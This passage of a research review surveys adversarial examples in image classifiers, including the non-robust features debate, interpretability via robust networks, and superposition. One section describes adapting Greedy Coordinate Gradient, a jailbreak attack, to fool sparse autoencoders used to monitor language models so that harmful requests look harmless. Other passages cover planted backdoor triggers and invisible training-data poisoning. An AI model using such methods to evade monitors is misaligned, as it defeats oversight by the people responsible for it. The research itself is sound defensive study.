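The next-class dataset is the harder test because the visible content of its images is misleading, not just uninformative. A network that learned to recognise cats by their shape would label every cat in the test set a deer. Ilyas and colleagues checked how often this happened by shifting the test labels in the same way. The network's predictions matched the shifted labels 16.2% of the time and the true labels 43.7% of the time. When they created the perturbations with a robust network instead, the predictions matched the shifted labels 65.5% of the time and the true labels 5.8% of the time, as expected if those perturbations contained few brittle patterns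 to learn from.

Szegedy's group had found in 2013 that adversarial examples transfer between networks, and this result suggests why. Two networks trained on similar photographs will learn similar brittle patterns, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one will often reverse it for the other. To test this explanation, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class dataset. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that dataset.

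### The 2019 exchange in *Distill*

In August 2019 *Distill*, an online machine learning journal, published several commentaries on the paper with replies from its authors. Some commentators had run new experiments, two of which changed how one should interpret the paper's results.

Goh (2019) asked in *Robust Feature Leakage* whether the random-label dataset might teach the network some robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explained how it could in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but an attack that pushes each image towards its new label may move the feature by 0.1 in that direction. The feature is robust because a change of 0.1 cannot reverse its sign, but it now correlates slightly with the label, and the network can learn to use that correlation.

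To measure the leak, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier, for which robustness can be calculated exactly, and trained a linear model on those features alone. The model reached 23.5% on the real test set when trained on the random-label data. This is a lower limit, because a deep network might find more leaks. Goh compared it with a total of 88%, which is the result for the simplified ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak is relatively larger than Goh suggested. The same method gave 6.8% with the next-class data, which is worse than guessing. Goh therefore advised caution about the random-label result and accepted the next-class one. Engstrom and colleagues agreed and said they had designed the next-class dataset partly to rule out such leaks.

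The more serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, and looked for perturbations that would fool the target network $f$ without fooling the others. The attack minimised

$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big]$$

so it pushed $f$ towards the wrong label and kept the ten others at the right one. Under the usual $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255, it fooled $f$ on 98.6% of images but carried over to a newly trained network on only 0.8%, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations. The new network scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned the visible content and nothing useful from the perturbations. Such adversarial examples are bugs in the sense that they exploit quirks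 of one network and have nothing to do with cats or deer.

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which bugs were the only possible explanation for adversarial examples. Its images were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can tell the black images from the white ones even if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But when a network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, moving the pixels by 0.01 changed its output on almost every test image. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

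Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. They meant that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful but brittle patterns would remain. They added that their account predicts perturbations that do not transfer and cannot teach a network anything. This is a fair defence of the experiments, but a retreat from the paper's title and from its abstract, which states that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed" to non-robust features.

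Another part of the reply is less convincing. Engstrom and colleagues cited the 43.7% and 16.2% as a sign that networks favour the brittle patterns over the visible content. But when Nakkiran ran the next-class experiment with ordinary PGD under the $\ell_\infty$ bound, the network favoured the visible content, by 40.4% to 23.7%. Under an $\ell_2$ bound it narrowly favoured the brittle patterns, by 33.2% to 27.3%. The network learned something real from the perturbations in every run, but which kind of feature it favours depends on the attack.

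Eric Wallace, another commentator, suggested that the new network was just copying the old one, as when engineers train a small network to imitate a large one. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the copying happens through features. If the first network's perturbations had relied on quirks that are useless for real photographs, the second network would have copied those quirks and failed the test.

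The formal definition fared worse than the experiments. For a linear feature $f(x) = a^\top x/\|a\|_\Sigma$, where $\|a\|_\Sigma$ scales the variance to 1, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that the robust usefulness splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

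The fraction measures how easily an attacker can move the feature, where $\|a\|_*$ is the $\ell_1$ norm for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker and the Euclidean norm for an $\ell_2$ attacker. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a useless one that is easy to move therefore produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. An attacker who exploits this mixture changes only the useless part, which most people would call a bug. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous, since for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all natural data.

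Engstrom and colleagues conceded that the definition allows such mixtures but pointed out that the mixtures cannot explain the next-class experiment. If the perturbations had changed only the useless parts, training on them would have taught the network nothing about real photographs. The evidence for non-robust features is therefore firmer than their definition, since no definition in the exchange distinguished them from the mixtures.

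### Tests since the exchange

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the main experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtaining 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with next-class labels. The second result is about ten points below the original but still well above chance.

They also measured how often standard attacks find bugs. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights, and compared the group's average prediction for an image before and after the perturbation. If the prediction hardly moved, they counted the adversarial example as a bug. If it changed as much as it would between real photographs of the two classes, they counted the perturbation as altering features of the data. With PGD at $\varepsilon = 3/255$, about 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10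 network moved the group's prediction by less than a tenth of the change between real photographs. At 8/255, the standard setting, 0.2% did.

This test counts whatever transfers as a feature, so it would count a bug shared by every network of one design. Crawford and colleagues gave two reasons to accept the test. First, training on examples that do not transfer taught a new network almost nothing, which confirms Nakkiran's result. Second, about 86% of such examples went back to their original label after the small random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, whereas 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the label the attacker wanted.

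Medical images contain brittle patterns too. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label experiment on five small-image datasets, including tissue slides and chest X-rays. The new networks reached 59% on the tissue slides (guessing gives 11%) and 82% on detecting pneumonia (guessing gives 50%). They concluded that these networks must rely on non-robust features alone. That conclusion is too strong, because Goh's leak affects random labels and they did not test for it.

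Their other comparison matters more in practice. On the tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%. But when they degraded the test images with blur, noise and similar faults, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 24.9% and the robust network's only to 45.8%. On similarly degraded retinal scans, the robust network scored 60.9% and the ordinary one 27.7%. The brittle patterns helped when the images resembled the training data and mostly hurt when they did not, although pneumonia detection was an exception. All the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the damage was artificial.

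The filtered dataset has held up less well in later tests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack under an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 4/255 to test networks trained on such data, and found robust accuracy of only 3.5%. Crawford and colleagues found 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network used as the filter. They traced the loss to non-robust features that had returned. When they used the new network as a filter, the resulting images again resembled their random starting points rather than their labeled classes. Robust features seem to contain brittle ones, so a network trained without attacks can learn the brittle parts again. This undermines the idea that cleaning the data is enough, and the suggestion that the 2019 result showed robustness to be mainly a property of the dataset.

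Li and colleagues also questioned whether non-robust features are useful across different ways of training. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with Ilyas's method and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels, networks learned to match two altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from normal images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", tied to one way of training, and compared them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark planted in training images to trigger a chosen label.

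The low scores are informative, but the comparison with a backdoor goes too far. Networks trained on non-robust features correctly classify unaltered photographs, which don't contain a planted mark. Ilyas and colleagues had claimed only that the patterns predict the label, which a pattern can do without helping to fill in a hidden patch.

Brittle patterns can also mislead a network without an attacker. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary and a robust network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of the images, and only the robust network was right on another 4.3%. They argue that in this 4.3%, fine detail overrides the visible content. Blurring the detail away let the ordinary network classify 31.8% of these images correctly. When they transplanted the detail to other photographs, the network gave those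 photographs the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time, so the effect depends on how the detail fits the rest of the picture.

Some of this would happen with any two imperfect networks, because they will always disagree on some images. And when images are selected because a network got them wrong, any change to them can only raise its score. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the misled group, but roughly as many new ones replaced them. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of a systematic weakness, but the same thing would happen if many of the images were borderline cases.

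### Bugs, features or both

Several facts that researchers have cited for the feature account also fit the opposing account. Adversarial examples may transfer because networks trained on the same data share useful patterns, or because they share the same mistakes. Adversarial training may lower accuracy because it removes useful patterns, or because it constrains the network too much in general. Robust networks also tend to be easier to interpret, but a general constraint might produce both this and the lower accuracy.

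The next-class experiment is the strongest evidence that adversarial examples exploit features, because it is hard to see how a network could learn to recognise real cats from perturbations that had nothing to do with cats. Nakkiran's examples prove that bugs also exist, but he needed ten extra networks and an added term in the attack to find them reliably. Crawford's measurements also support the features explanation, since ordinary attacks of the standard size rarely found bugs. At that size, most adversarial examples for ordinary image classifiers probably exploit useful patterns.

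Researchers still disagree about smaller perturbations and about causes. Bugs made up a large share of Crawford's successful attacks at 3/255, and the smallest perturbation that fools a network is often the one that matters for security. Some researchers also argue, in an account known as superposition, that bugs should be common by default because features must interfere with each other when a network stores more of them than it has dimensions. Evidence that attacks change useful features does not rule this out, because interference could be what makes those features so easy to change.

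### Right for reasons a person cannot see

Whether adversarial examples come mostly from bugs or from features, the next-class experiment changed what we can conclude from a high test score. A classifier may label unaltered photographs correctly using patterns that nobody looking at the photographs could find or check. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, concludes that these features are useful for predicting labels even though people cannot recognise them, and are not just quirks of a particular training set.

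Predictive patterns that people cannot see make it harder to explain what a network is doing. Ilyas and colleagues warned that methods that force explanations to look sensible may hide the patterns the network relies on. Getting explanations that are both understandable and true requires changing how the network learns, for example through adversarial training. Mouton and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether doctors would prefer a more accurate network or one whose reasons they can follow, and suggest asking them.

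Nakkiran noticed a security risk in this result, because if a network can learn the true classes from perturbed images with shifted labels, it should also learn shifted classes from perturbed images with correct labels. Based on the original CIFAR-10 results, an attacker who could invisibly alter every training image could make the trained network give the shifted label 43.7% of the time, and a person checking the training data would see nothing wrong.

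Two related lines of research also study networks that get correct answers using the wrong cues. Work on texture bias, led by Robert Geirhos, found that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture where people would use shape. Work on shortcut learning covers any cue that works on the usual test data but fails elsewhere, such as a grassy background used to identify a cow. People can see textures and backgrounds, even if they give them less weight, whereas non-robust features are mostly invisible to them.

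Neither line of research came out of the 2019 paper. Ilyas and colleagues cite the texture study as related work, so it came first, and researchers who study changes in data had long held that models rely on superficial correlations. The later adversarial papers also borrow from shortcut research. Both Crawford's and Zhang's groups cite the 2020 review of shortcut learning by Geirhos and colleagues when they introduce non-robust features, and Li's group adopted the word "shortcut" to describe its own conclusion. The adversarial work added a way to separate invisible cues from visible ones and to measure how much a network can learn from the invisible ones alone.

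## What robust networks and attacks reveal about a model's workings

Adversarial training lowers a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs but makes the network easier to study. A robust model's predictions depend more on edges and shapes that people can recognise, and researchers can use the model to generate images. Attacks are also useful for interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Researchers use them to test explanations of a network and to search for faults in the network itself.

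### Gradients that look like objects

To see which pixels matter to a classifier, researchers calculate the input gradient, the rate at which the loss or a class score changes as each pixel changes. A picture of this gradient is one kind of saliency map. For an ordinary network, the map usually looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues found that after adversarial training, the map follows the edges and outlines of the object, with no processing except clipping and rescaling.

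Their toy model suggests why. The gradient of a linear classifier's score is its list of weights. An ordinary classifier spreads its weight over the 100 weak components, while a robust one puts its weight on $x_1$, the component that represents what people see. In a photograph, the ordinary network's gradient also mixes many faint patterns that people cannot recognise. Adversarial training penalises those patterns, so larger structures dominate the gradient.

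Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with a much larger bound than they had used in training. The attack produced a noisy copy of the original photograph when run against an ordinary network, but the result often looked like a real example of another class when the network was robust.

Other ways of making a network robust have a similar effect. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found recognisable gradients in classifiers that use randomised smoothing. Training with perturbations that attack the saliency map itself, as in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019), made the maps clearer even on unaltered images.

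For linear models the connection is exact, according to *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019). If a classifier decides by the sign of $w^\top x$, the smallest change that flips its answer has length

$$\frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|_2}=\|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient $w$. For an image of a given length, the classifier is therefore more robust the more closely its gradient resembles the image. In experiments with neural networks, the connection was stronger the more linear the network was. But resemblance to the image is a crude measure, because a gradient can resemble the whole picture without showing which part of it matters.

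### Running a network backwards

The second-to-last layer of a classifier turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its representation $R(x)$, from which the last layer calculates the class scores. If the numbers described what the image shows, two images with the same representation would look alike. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* by adjusting a starting image until its representation matched that of a target image, the same procedure Ilyas's group had used to filter CIFAR-10.

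With an ordinary network, the adjusted image had nearly the same representation as the target but still looked like the starting image. With a robust network, the adjusted image looked like the target, whatever the starting image was. This worked even for targets from classes that were not in the training data.

The group then limited how far the starting image could change. A small change was enough to bring the ordinary network's representation close to the target, but the robust network needed a change far larger than the $\varepsilon$ used in its training. This is surprising because adversarial training only constrains a network within $\varepsilon$ of each training image. The training seems to have changed the features themselves, not just the network's behavior near those images.

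Feature visualisation is a related technique, in which researchers look for the change $\delta$ to a starting image $x_0$ that makes one component of the representation as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

Ordinary networks tend to give meaningless patterns, so researchers usually add restrictions, such as shifting the image randomly between steps or penalising unnatural-looking patterns. Engstrom and colleagues objected that these restrictions make it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network. Their robust networks produced recognisable features, such as stripes, without such restrictions. A component gave the same feature from different starting images, and that feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the component most strongly.

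Most of this evidence is sample pictures, and the group did not count how often people could name a feature. The agreement with test photographs is still good evidence, because it shows that the pictures are related to how the network responds to real images.

### Drawing with a classifier

If following a robust network's gradient adds recognisable features to a picture, a classifier should be able to create images. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, tried this with standard networks trained only to classify. To generate a picture of class $y$, they drew a random blur $x_0$ from a normal distribution fitted to the pixels of that class, then used PGD to solve

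$$x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(x',y)$$

Small changes to the objective adapted the method to other tasks. Here $m$ is 1 in the region to be changed and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the rest of the picture must stay the same:

| Task | What PGD minimises | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing region | $L(x',y)+\lambda\|(x-x')\odot(1-m)\|_2$ | The label $y$ is known or predicted |
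| Sharpen a small image | $L(x',y)$ | The result must stay close to an enlarged copy |
| Turn a horse into a zebra | $L(x',\text{zebra})$ | The classifier learned only horses and zebras |
| Paint a feature $f$ onto a region | $-R(x')_f+\lambda\|(x-x')\odot(1-m)\|$ | None |

On ImageNet, the classifier's generated pictures had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. This score is high when another classifier labels the pictures confidently and the labels are varied. The classifier did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues convincingly attributed the conflict to their pictures being, in effect, adversarial examples, which transfer to the classifier that calculates the Inception Score. The Fréchet Inception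 Distance is therefore the fairer measure, and BigGAN was the better generator.

The sharpening results were also modest, at 21.53 decibels on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 21.30 for simple interpolation. The work is interesting because a network with no training in drawing could do all these tasks, even though the ImageNet model classified only 45% of images correctly.

The pictures could also show that a classifier relied on a bad cue. The group had trouble turning horses into zebras with a classifier trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ perturbations because the classifier relied on the background instead of the animal.

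Robust classifiers are also useful with diffusion models, which have since become a standard way to generate images. A classifier's gradient can steer a diffusion model towards a chosen class, and *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better images when that classifier is robust.

### Why robust networks have recognisable gradients

Real photographs make up a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers often picture this part as a thin curved surface, or manifold. A small change to a photograph can move it along the surface, to another plausible photograph, or off the surface, to an image no camera would produce. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) argued that a network's gradients look recognisable when the network responds much less to changes off the surface than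 to changes along it.

Suppose $u$ is small random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part that points off the surface. For a network output $f$, the change $f(x+u)-f(x)$ is roughly $\nabla f(x)^\top u$, and the average of its square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. The same calculation works for the off-surface part alone, so as the noise shrinks,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\ \longrightarrow\ \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

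If off-surface noise accounts for 10% of the network's squared response, then the gradient's off-surface component makes up 10% of its squared length. So if a network does not respond to off-surface noise, its gradient must lie along the surface.

It is less obvious why robust training should produce such a network, since it penalises sensitivity in every direction. The simplest case is a penalty on the length of the gradient, which splits into two parts:

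$$\lambda\|\nabla f(x)\|^2=\lambda\|\nabla_{\text{on}}f(x)\|^2+\lambda\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f(x)\|^2$$

The network needs some sensitivity to changes along the surface to tell one class from another. It can reduce its sensitivity to changes off the surface without losing accuracy, because there are no training images there.

Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. As they made the training more robust, sensitivity off the surface fell first, while sensitivity along it hardly changed. When they increased robustness further, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most like those of a diffusion model at an intermediate level of robustness, so a more robust network does not always have clearer gradients.

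They also argued that the gradient of an ideal classifier should leave out anything unrelated to the label, such as the background of a photograph when it tells you nothing about the animal. To test this, they added a distracting letter "A" to MNIST images. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

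The theory does not fully explain why people can recognise the gradients. People cannot see the faint patterns in the next-class experiment, but the patterns carry information about the label, so an ideal classifier would use them and its gradient would include them. Srinivas and colleagues used diffusion gradients as a standard, but these came from noisy images, and the noise may have hidden such patterns. They acknowledged that these gradients are only a stand-in for those of an ideal classifier, and that they had not proved that robust training must reduce off-surface sensitivity.

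### Whether recognisable gradients make a network robust

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the connection in the other direction. They trained networks on unaltered images only, but added a term to the loss that rewards gradients for pointing in chosen directions $g$:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,g(x,c)\big)\Big)$$

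The sum runs over all classes $c$, and $f_c$ is the network's output for class $c$. Their best source of directions was a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid c)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

For the class "cat", this takes the direction that makes the image more like a photograph of a cat and subtracts the direction that makes it more like a photograph of anything. They also tried a much cruder choice, with $g$ pointing from each image towards one arbitrary training image of class $c$. The results for a standard network on CIFAR-10, tested with AutoAttack, were:

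| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Training the gradients clearly made the network more robust, although adversarial training did better against the type of attack it was designed for. Ganz and colleagues also found that a larger $\lambda$ made the gradients more recognisable and increased robust accuracy. Adding their term to TRADES, a form of adversarial training, raised its accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks from 43.5% to 45.8%.

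But the second row of the table casts doubt on whether the robustness comes from recognisable gradients. One arbitrary picture of a cat is a poor guide to what would make another image look like a cat, yet using one gave most of the $\ell_2$ robustness. The direction towards a fixed picture barely changes when the image changes slightly, so the extra term also forces the gradient to vary smoothly. Smoothness alone would make a network harder to attack, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

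### Changing the explanation without changing the answer

If a doctor uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy, it matters whether the map is reliable as well as whether the diagnosis is right. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked the map and left the diagnosis alone. For an explanation $I(x)$ and a measure of difference $D$, they solved

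$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to the predicted label staying the same}$$

Researchers attacked three kinds of saliency map on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network had classified correctly. One was the plain gradient. The other two were integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compare the image with a reference image. The attacks could change all three maps dramatically without visibly changing the photograph, though integrated gradients were the hardest to attack. In one case, the network still correctly classified the photograph as "trailer truck", but the map highlighted a cloud above the truck.

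Some of the figures exaggerate the effect of the attacks, because even random changes of eight brightness steps left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. But the overall shape of the map changed little under random noise and a great deal under attack.

Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, a method for estimating which training images contributed most to a prediction. On average, a perturbation of eight brightness steps replaced three of the five most influential images. For one photograph of a sunflower, the most influential images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses, even though the network's confidence in the sunflower label had increased.

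These attacks are possible because networks are not linear. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its map cannot change. The simplest curved model has the score $g(w^\top x)$, and a perturbation changes each pixel's gradient by a proportion of roughly

$$w^\top\delta\;\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

With $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, the first factor becomes $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the same sum of many small contributions that makes ordinary adversarial examples possible. This model is too simple to explain a shifted map, though, because every pixel changes by the same proportion and their relative importance stays the same. With two curved units, the gradient is

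$$g'(w_1^\top x)\,w_1+g'(w_2^\top x)\,w_2$$

and an attacker can move the emphasis from the pattern $w_1$ to the pattern $w_2$. On CIFAR-10, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changed the map fastest was usually close to a right angle to the one that changed the prediction fastest. This helps explain how one can change without the other.

They pointed out that the saliency methods were still working correctly. A gradient describes how the network responds at a single input, and the network does respond differently at the altered image. It is a mistake to read a saliency map as a general account of why the network classifies a picture as a truck.

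Someone who can alter the model has even more freedom, since fine-tuning can change a network's saliency maps drastically with little loss of accuracy. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues built networks that behave normally on photographs but produce arbitrary pictures when someone visualises their features. They also found that ordinary networks process these synthetic pictures very differently from photographs. A clear visualisation therefore needs checking against real images, as Engstrom's group did.

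### Sparse autoencoders under attack

Much interpretability research now concerns language models, and one of its common tools is the sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations $h$ as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$z=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\phi$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of $h$. Researchers hope that each entry of $z$ stands for one concept that people can understand.

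Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether these concepts survive a change of a single token, which is a word or part of a word. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack first designed to find prompts that make chatbots give harmful answers. It uses gradients to choose promising replacement tokens, tries them, and keeps the best one. To compare two texts, they took the $k$ most active entries for each, written $\mathcal{I}_k$, and measured the overlap:

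$$\frac{|\mathcal{I}_k(z_1)\cap\mathcal{I}_k(z_2)|}{k}$$

In one example, replacing a single token doubled the overlap between the concepts detected in two unrelated texts. Similar attacks switched individual concepts on or off. The attacks worked in most of the settings tested, on versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3, without much change to the language model's own activations. Someone might use such an attack to disguise a harmful request so that its concepts look harmless. Li and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders may be unsuitable for monitoring models unless they can be made more stable.

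Replacing one token is a larger change than shifting a photograph's pixels by a few brightness steps, because it can alter the meaning of a short sentence. But the language model's activations change little, which suggests that much of the instability comes from the autoencoder. The overlap measure also counts the loss of a barely active concept from the top $k$ the same as the loss of a strong one. This makes the result more worrying for monitoring particular concepts than for studying the strongest ones.

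### Attacks that help people find faults

An ordinary adversarial perturbation proves that a network has a weakness but rarely reveals what it is. Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to make attacks more informative in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools* (2021). They changed the internal activations of an image generator rather than adjusting pixels directly. The resulting perturbations had visible shapes and textures, from which a person could guess which feature the network wrongly associated with a class.

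Researchers tested guesses that a network associates an object with the wrong class by pasting a photograph of that object into another natural image. If a guess was right, the network should make the predicted mistake, and in several cases it did. These results are stronger evidence than a convincing picture, because they confirmed predictions about how the network would behave on new images.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested whether tools for interpreting networks help people find faults in them. The researchers planted 12 faults in an image classifier by training it to give a wrong label whenever a certain trigger (a patch, style or object) appeared. Because they knew what the faults were, they could check whether each tool helped people discover them. They tested 16 methods that highlight important parts of an image, which often failed even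 on images that contained the trigger. They also tested seven methods that synthesise images without needing examples of the trigger, and tried to improve on the best of them.

Checking whether a tool finds planted faults is a better test than asking whether its explanations look reasonable. However, the test favours visible faults, because the researchers chose triggers that people could recognise. A tool could find all 12 triggers and still miss predictive patterns that people cannot see. Faults that arise by accident may also be less distinct than planted ones.

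### What clearer pictures say about ordinary models

An image generated from a robust network shows what that network has learned, but not what an ordinary network has learned, because adversarial training changes the features. Engstrom's group described adversarial training as a way to build assumptions about human vision into a model. This avoids adding assumptions when generating the image, but it means studying a different model. Casper's attacks need no retraining, so they are more useful for understanding a network already in use.

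Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) argue in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* that ordinary networks do contain some recognisable features. Many networks have units that pass on positive values and block negative ones. A blocked unit contributes nothing to the gradient, so a tiny change to the image can suddenly add or remove a unit's contribution. Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced this on-off switch with a gradual one when calculating the explanation, and left the network's predictions unchanged.

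Following the new direction for ten steps added ostrich necks, eyes and beaks to photographs that contained no ostriches, while following the ordinary gradient mostly added noise. Replacing gradients with the new method improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons across three networks and five measures of quality.

The gradual switch roughly averages the network's response over nearby inputs, much as randomised smoothing does. Averaging could reveal features that the raw gradient hides, but it could also remove brittle patterns that the network also relies on. The ostrich pictures therefore show that an ordinary network has learned something about ostriches that people can recognise, but they don't show that its predictions depend only on this.

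Robust training may also make language models easier to analyze. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), Elimadi continued training two copies of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, on the same text. One copy was trained normally, while the other also had to predict text after a ten-step PGD attack on its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Both copies still completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name more than 99% of the time.

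A sparse autoencoder trained on the robust copy had 26% fewer features active on this task. But fewer features need not mean a simpler mechanism, so Elimadi also measured the circuit, the set of connections the model needs to do the task. He kept the $k$ connections that seemed most important and gave all the others the values they would have if the names were swapped. If $Y$ is the model's preference for the right name, the circuit's faithfulness is

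$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{swapped})}{Y(\text{original})-Y(\text{swapped})}$$

The number of connections needed, out of 32,491, was:

| Faithfulness | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model was much simpler only when the circuit had to reproduce nearly all of the behaviour. Elimadi found the same advantage with other strengths of adversarial training and with a different text dataset. The counts are approximate because he tested only certain circuit sizes and used an estimate to rank the connections.

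The robust copy was also worse at choosing a year later than the one given in the prompt, with its score falling from 0.67 to 0.44. Adversarial training had changed what the model could do as well as how it did it, so anyone who wants to explain the original model can't simply study the robust one instead.

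## Superposition as an explanation of adversarial examples

Superposition may make neural networks both hard to interpret and easy to fool. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. The interference is slight on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change many features a little so that their interference adds up. Experiments on small artificial networks show that superposition can cause adversarial examples. There is much less evidence that it is the main cause in real image classifiers.

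### How overlapping features interfere

A layer's activations $h$ are a list of $d$ numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with $d$ dimensions. Many interpretability researchers assume that each feature has its own direction $v_i$ in this space, and that the activations are roughly the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of its feature. If the directions have length 1, later layers can read feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$:

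$$v_j^\top h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own strength, and the sum is interference from the other features. Two directions at right angles do not interfere, because their dot product is zero. But at most $d$ directions can all be at right angles to each other, so a layer that stores more than $d$ features will have some interference.

The arrangement works because most features are absent from most inputs. Few photographs contain a dog's snout, for example. Most of the $a_i$ are therefore zero, and the network can remove the small interference that remains by subtracting a little from each readout and setting negative results to zero. A space with many dimensions also has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues,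 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, a common image classifier that calculates scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers.

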